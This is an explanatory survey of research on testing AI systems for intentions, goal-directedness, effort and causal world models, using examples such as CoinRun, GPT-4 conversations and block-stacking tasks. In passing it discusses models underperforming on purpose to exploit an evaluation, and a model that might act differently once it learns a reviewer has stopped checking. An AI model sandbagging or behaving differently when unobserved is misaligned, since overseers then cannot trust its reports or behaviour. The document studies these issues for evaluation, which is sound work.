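To test for intention, we switch to the other action but keep X at the value the original action would have produced. This reverses the test for an instrumental control incentive, in which we keep the original action but give X the value another action would have produced. The mouse on the original ice has a control incentive on its position and also intends to affect it. If it went left but ended up where going right would have taken it, it would earn 0.7, as much as if it had gone right.

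The full definition fixes X only in as many cases as necessary, which separates intended outcomes from lucky ones. For the mouse, we only need to fix its position in the case where it keeps its grip and the cheese is on the right. Going left would then earn 0.675 in that case and 0.3 in the others, for a total of 0.975. So the mouse intends to reach the right-hand square in that case. It doesn't intend to reach the left-hand square when it slips and happens to find cheese there.

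An agent can also have several reasons that are sufficient only in combination. Suppose again that going left gives the mouse a shock that lowers its utility by 5. Guaranteeing its position wouldn't make going left worthwhile, because of the shock. Guaranteeing no shock wouldn't either, because going left would still yield only 0.3. Guaranteeing both would make the two directions equally good, so the mouse intends both outcomes.

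The paper proves that a graph allows an intention under the same condition as a control incentive, but a particular system can have one without the other. One of the paper's examples is CoinRun, a video game in which a program earns its reward by collecting a coin. The coin is normally at the far right of the level. In earlier experiments, a program trained this way learned to run to the far right, and it kept doing so when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it.

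The task gave the program an incentive to control whether it got the coin, but getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. The paper notes that the coin could still have been one of several reasons, since nobody can check every combination of outcomes. A program trained with coins in many different places changed course when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

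### Testing a language model's intentions

A tester usually can't see what a system believes or values, so *The Reasons that Agents Act* also gives a behavioural definition. It represents the system as a function from interventions to policies, following Kenton and colleagues. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if it would change its policy once that outcome was guaranteed. (As before, no smaller set of outcomes may be enough.)

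The two definitions agree if the system acts optimally after every intervention and keeps its original policy only while that policy is strictly better than the alternatives. The second condition matters because a guarantee can make two policies equally good. When the mouse's position is guaranteed, both directions earn 0.7, so a mouse might keep going right out of habit. It would then show no behavioural intention, even though it had originally gone right to reach the cheese.

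The paper demonstrates the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised taking the aspirin. The paper treats this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help.

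In another demonstration, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When it was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys.

A third case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. The paper gives two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in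 which case the intention may have been real.

The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and named the explosive, so either could explain the refusal. A tester could separate the two with another run in which the user says they don't know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would be a better explanation than the guarantee. The ambulance case needs a similar control, such as a user who mentions that an ambulance drove past that morning.

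Each demonstration is a single conversation, so the results don't show how often GPT-4 would have behaved this way. The paper also counts any change in the meaning of GPT-4's output as a change of policy, and notes that it is unclear how well the terms "agent" and "policy" fit language models.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Intention is a yes-or-no matter for each outcome. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how strongly behaviour points to a goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system if this helps us predict what it will do. It has four steps:

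1. Choose the decision, the variables that the system might be trying to influence, and a utility function over those variables.
2. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent agents that pursue the same goal with different degrees of competence.
3. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system does. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the system's actions.
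4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

For a single decision, the policies in step 2 choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β represents how rational the agent is. At β = 0, the agent acts at random.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best prediction has β = log 2, which assigns a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese. This prediction scores 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A random guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible with two actions.

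If the utility function isn't known, one can search for the one that gives the highest MEG. MEG doesn't depend on the scale of the utility, and it is zero if the decision can't affect the utility.

One advantage of MEG is that it gives the same result whichever variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues' procedure depends on those labels. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a mouse that sees the cheese has the same causal structure as one that adapts to where the cheese usually is, but the procedure finds an agent only if the modeller labels the cheese's location as a mechanism. The same choice arises with a language model's notes, which could be treated as part of its policy or as a separate variable.

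But MEG can't distinguish the mouse on the ice from the clockwork toy that always rolls right. Both always take the best action, so both score 0.69. If somebody moves the cheese to the left, the mouse learns to go left and still scores 0.69. The toy keeps rolling right but also still scores 0.69, because the standard measure counts consistently avoiding a goal as highly as consistently pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. The toy's score would then drop to −0.69, so comparing scores from before and after the move would distinguish it from the mouse. The researchers leave interventions like moving the cheese to future work.

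"Measuring Goal-Directedness" reports tests of its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on programs in a small grid world with a cliff. A policy that acted at random 10% of the time had a MEG of 2.4 towards the real reward, and one that did so 90% of the time had a MEG of 0.008. In a second experiment with optimal policies, MEG was 37.8 when the goal was one square wide and 16.8 when it was three squares wide, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal.

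The MEG score depends heavily on which variables the tester chooses. Any deterministic policy has the highest possible MEG towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. If the tester omits the variable that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that MacDermott and colleagues' definition has conceptual and technical problems, that searching for goals in a model's internal states also has problems, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The last claim seems right if it means that a system has no single score independent of the tester's choices. But MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and two testers who agree on the variables, the utility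 and the environment should get the same answer.

### Lack of ability or lack of effort?

A system may do badly because it can't do better or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by defining goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

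Suppose a model has to stack two blocks as high as possible. Randomly chosen pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and the model's abilities would allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, its score is 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

To estimate what a model could do, the researchers divided each task into parts and tested the model on the parts separately:

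| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the highest two-block tower, using noisy measurements | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of similar height | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Find such an arrangement and build it | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
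| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of these |

In the information-gathering task, for example, they added the model's errors in estimating a single block's height to the blocks' true heights, then calculated how high a tower the model would build from the two blocks that seemed tallest. They repeated this 10,000 times to get the performance expected if the model fully used its measuring ability. In the plan-and-execute task, a random action replaced the model's choice 20% of the time, and irrelevant text from Wikipedia appeared in 20% of the updates.

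The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task 30 times with three blocks, 30 times with four and 30 times with five. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it, so they got lower goal-directedness scores.

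The clearest sign of low effort was that every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when estimating a block's height was the whole task. A single measurement of an 8 cm block was typically off by about 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements would have reduced this error to 0.2 cm. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

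Everitt and colleagues considered whether longer conversations were simply harder for the models. When they gave the Gemini models the parts of the task one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task. The models also ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect a fairly stable property of each model.

The method can only detect a difference in effort between the subtasks and the full task. A model that made half an effort on both would seem less able than it is, and could score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks take less motivation, and a model that deliberately underperformed could exploit that assumption. They also measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model might take few measurements because it is pursuing a different goal, such as keeping its answers short, which its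 developers may have trained it to do.

None of the four tasks changes the consequences of the model's actions to see whether it adapts. In the closest experiment, the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Its performance on information gathering fell, as one would expect of an agent that had learned its choices made no difference. But the message also suggested not trying, so the drop is equally consistent with the model following that suggestion. Encouragement to "really go for it" raised performance, but it stayed well below what the model could have achieved by fully using its abilities.

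All eight models are old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, although the researchers had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

### What adaptation reveals about a system's model of the world

A system that adapts well to many changes must have information about how the world works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, make this precise for diagrams with a single decision and a single utility. They consider an agent that gives an optimal policy for each of a large set of changes to the environment. They prove that, for almost all such problems, these policies are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of the utility. (The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable never affects expected utility.)

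The umbrella example shows how this works, if we let utility depend directly on rain and the umbrella. The person can't see the weather, and should carry the umbrella when the probability of rain is above 0.3. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely the person thinks rain is. The experimenter offers to make it rain artificially with probability m and otherwise leave the weather alone. The total probability of rain is then

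m + (1 − m)r.

If the person starts carrying the umbrella at m = 0.125, this total must equal 0.3 at that point, so r = 0.2. Richens and Everitt use the same method on a larger scale in their proof. They find the mixtures of changes at which the best policy switches, then calculate the probabilities from those mixtures.

If the policies are only nearly optimal, one can recover an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to the loss of utility when that loss is small. Richens and Everitt also show that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies, so having one is both necessary and sufficient for adapting well.

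The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect any environment variable on which the utility depends. No path then runs from the decision through a chance variable to the utility, so the graph admits no control incentive on any chance variable. The theorem therefore covers the university's grade predictor, but not the mouse or the recommender. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites, addresses problems in which the decision does affect such variables.

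The theorem concerns an agent that can produce a good policy for each change. If developers retrain a system after every change, the system can learn what it needs from the new data, so its success doesn't show that the earlier version had a model of the world.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result that does allow actions to affect the environment. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it, and the environment stays the same. Goals can be sequences of up to n steps, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's policy alone, one can then estimate the probability P of any transition between states with an error of at most

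√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose P is the mouse's 0.75 chance of keeping its grip and δ is 0.1. The error is at most about 0.20 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and about 0.06 if it can handle goals of 101 steps.

The method is to offer the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and see which one it attempts. For example, one could ask a robot mouse to commit to keeping its grip on either more than k of its next 100 moves or at most k. A good agent will choose the first option when k is well below 75 and the second when k is well above 75. The value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of P.

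An agent that only has to achieve immediate outcomes doesn't need this information. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. A mouse that wants to be in the right-hand square after one move should go right whether its chance of keeping its grip is 0.51 or 0.99.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and follows a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses more general conditions. In both the 2024 and 2025 results, "having a model" means someone could reconstruct one from the system's behaviour. Neither result shows that the system uses such a model when it acts.

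### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

To recover a world model this way, the tester has to know the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of the world. A tester who knows neither the goal nor the model can't simply apply both methods. A mouse that always goes right may like cheese and believe it is on the right, or dislike cheese and believe it is on the left. The same problem arises with GPT-4 and the explosive, where a new belief about the text or a different balance of goals could have changed the behaviour.

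Different explanations can fit everything a system has done so far but predict different behaviour later. In the game CoinRun, running to the end and getting the coin required the same actions until someone moved the coin. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides an agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what the agent will do in an environment where nobody has seen it act. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on what we can learn about such agents from behavioural data alone.

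A tester may be even less certain in practice, because the assumption could be false. The clockwork toy has no world model, but on the original ice it behaves exactly like the mouse.

So a tester learns most by trying the changes that matter in deployment. Suppose a model never attempts a deletion that the reviewer would block. It may be following the reviewer's wishes or just avoiding wasted effort. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the reviewer checks every deletion, however long the simulation runs. To tell which is right, the tester has to let the model learn that the reviewer has stopped checking and see what it deletes.
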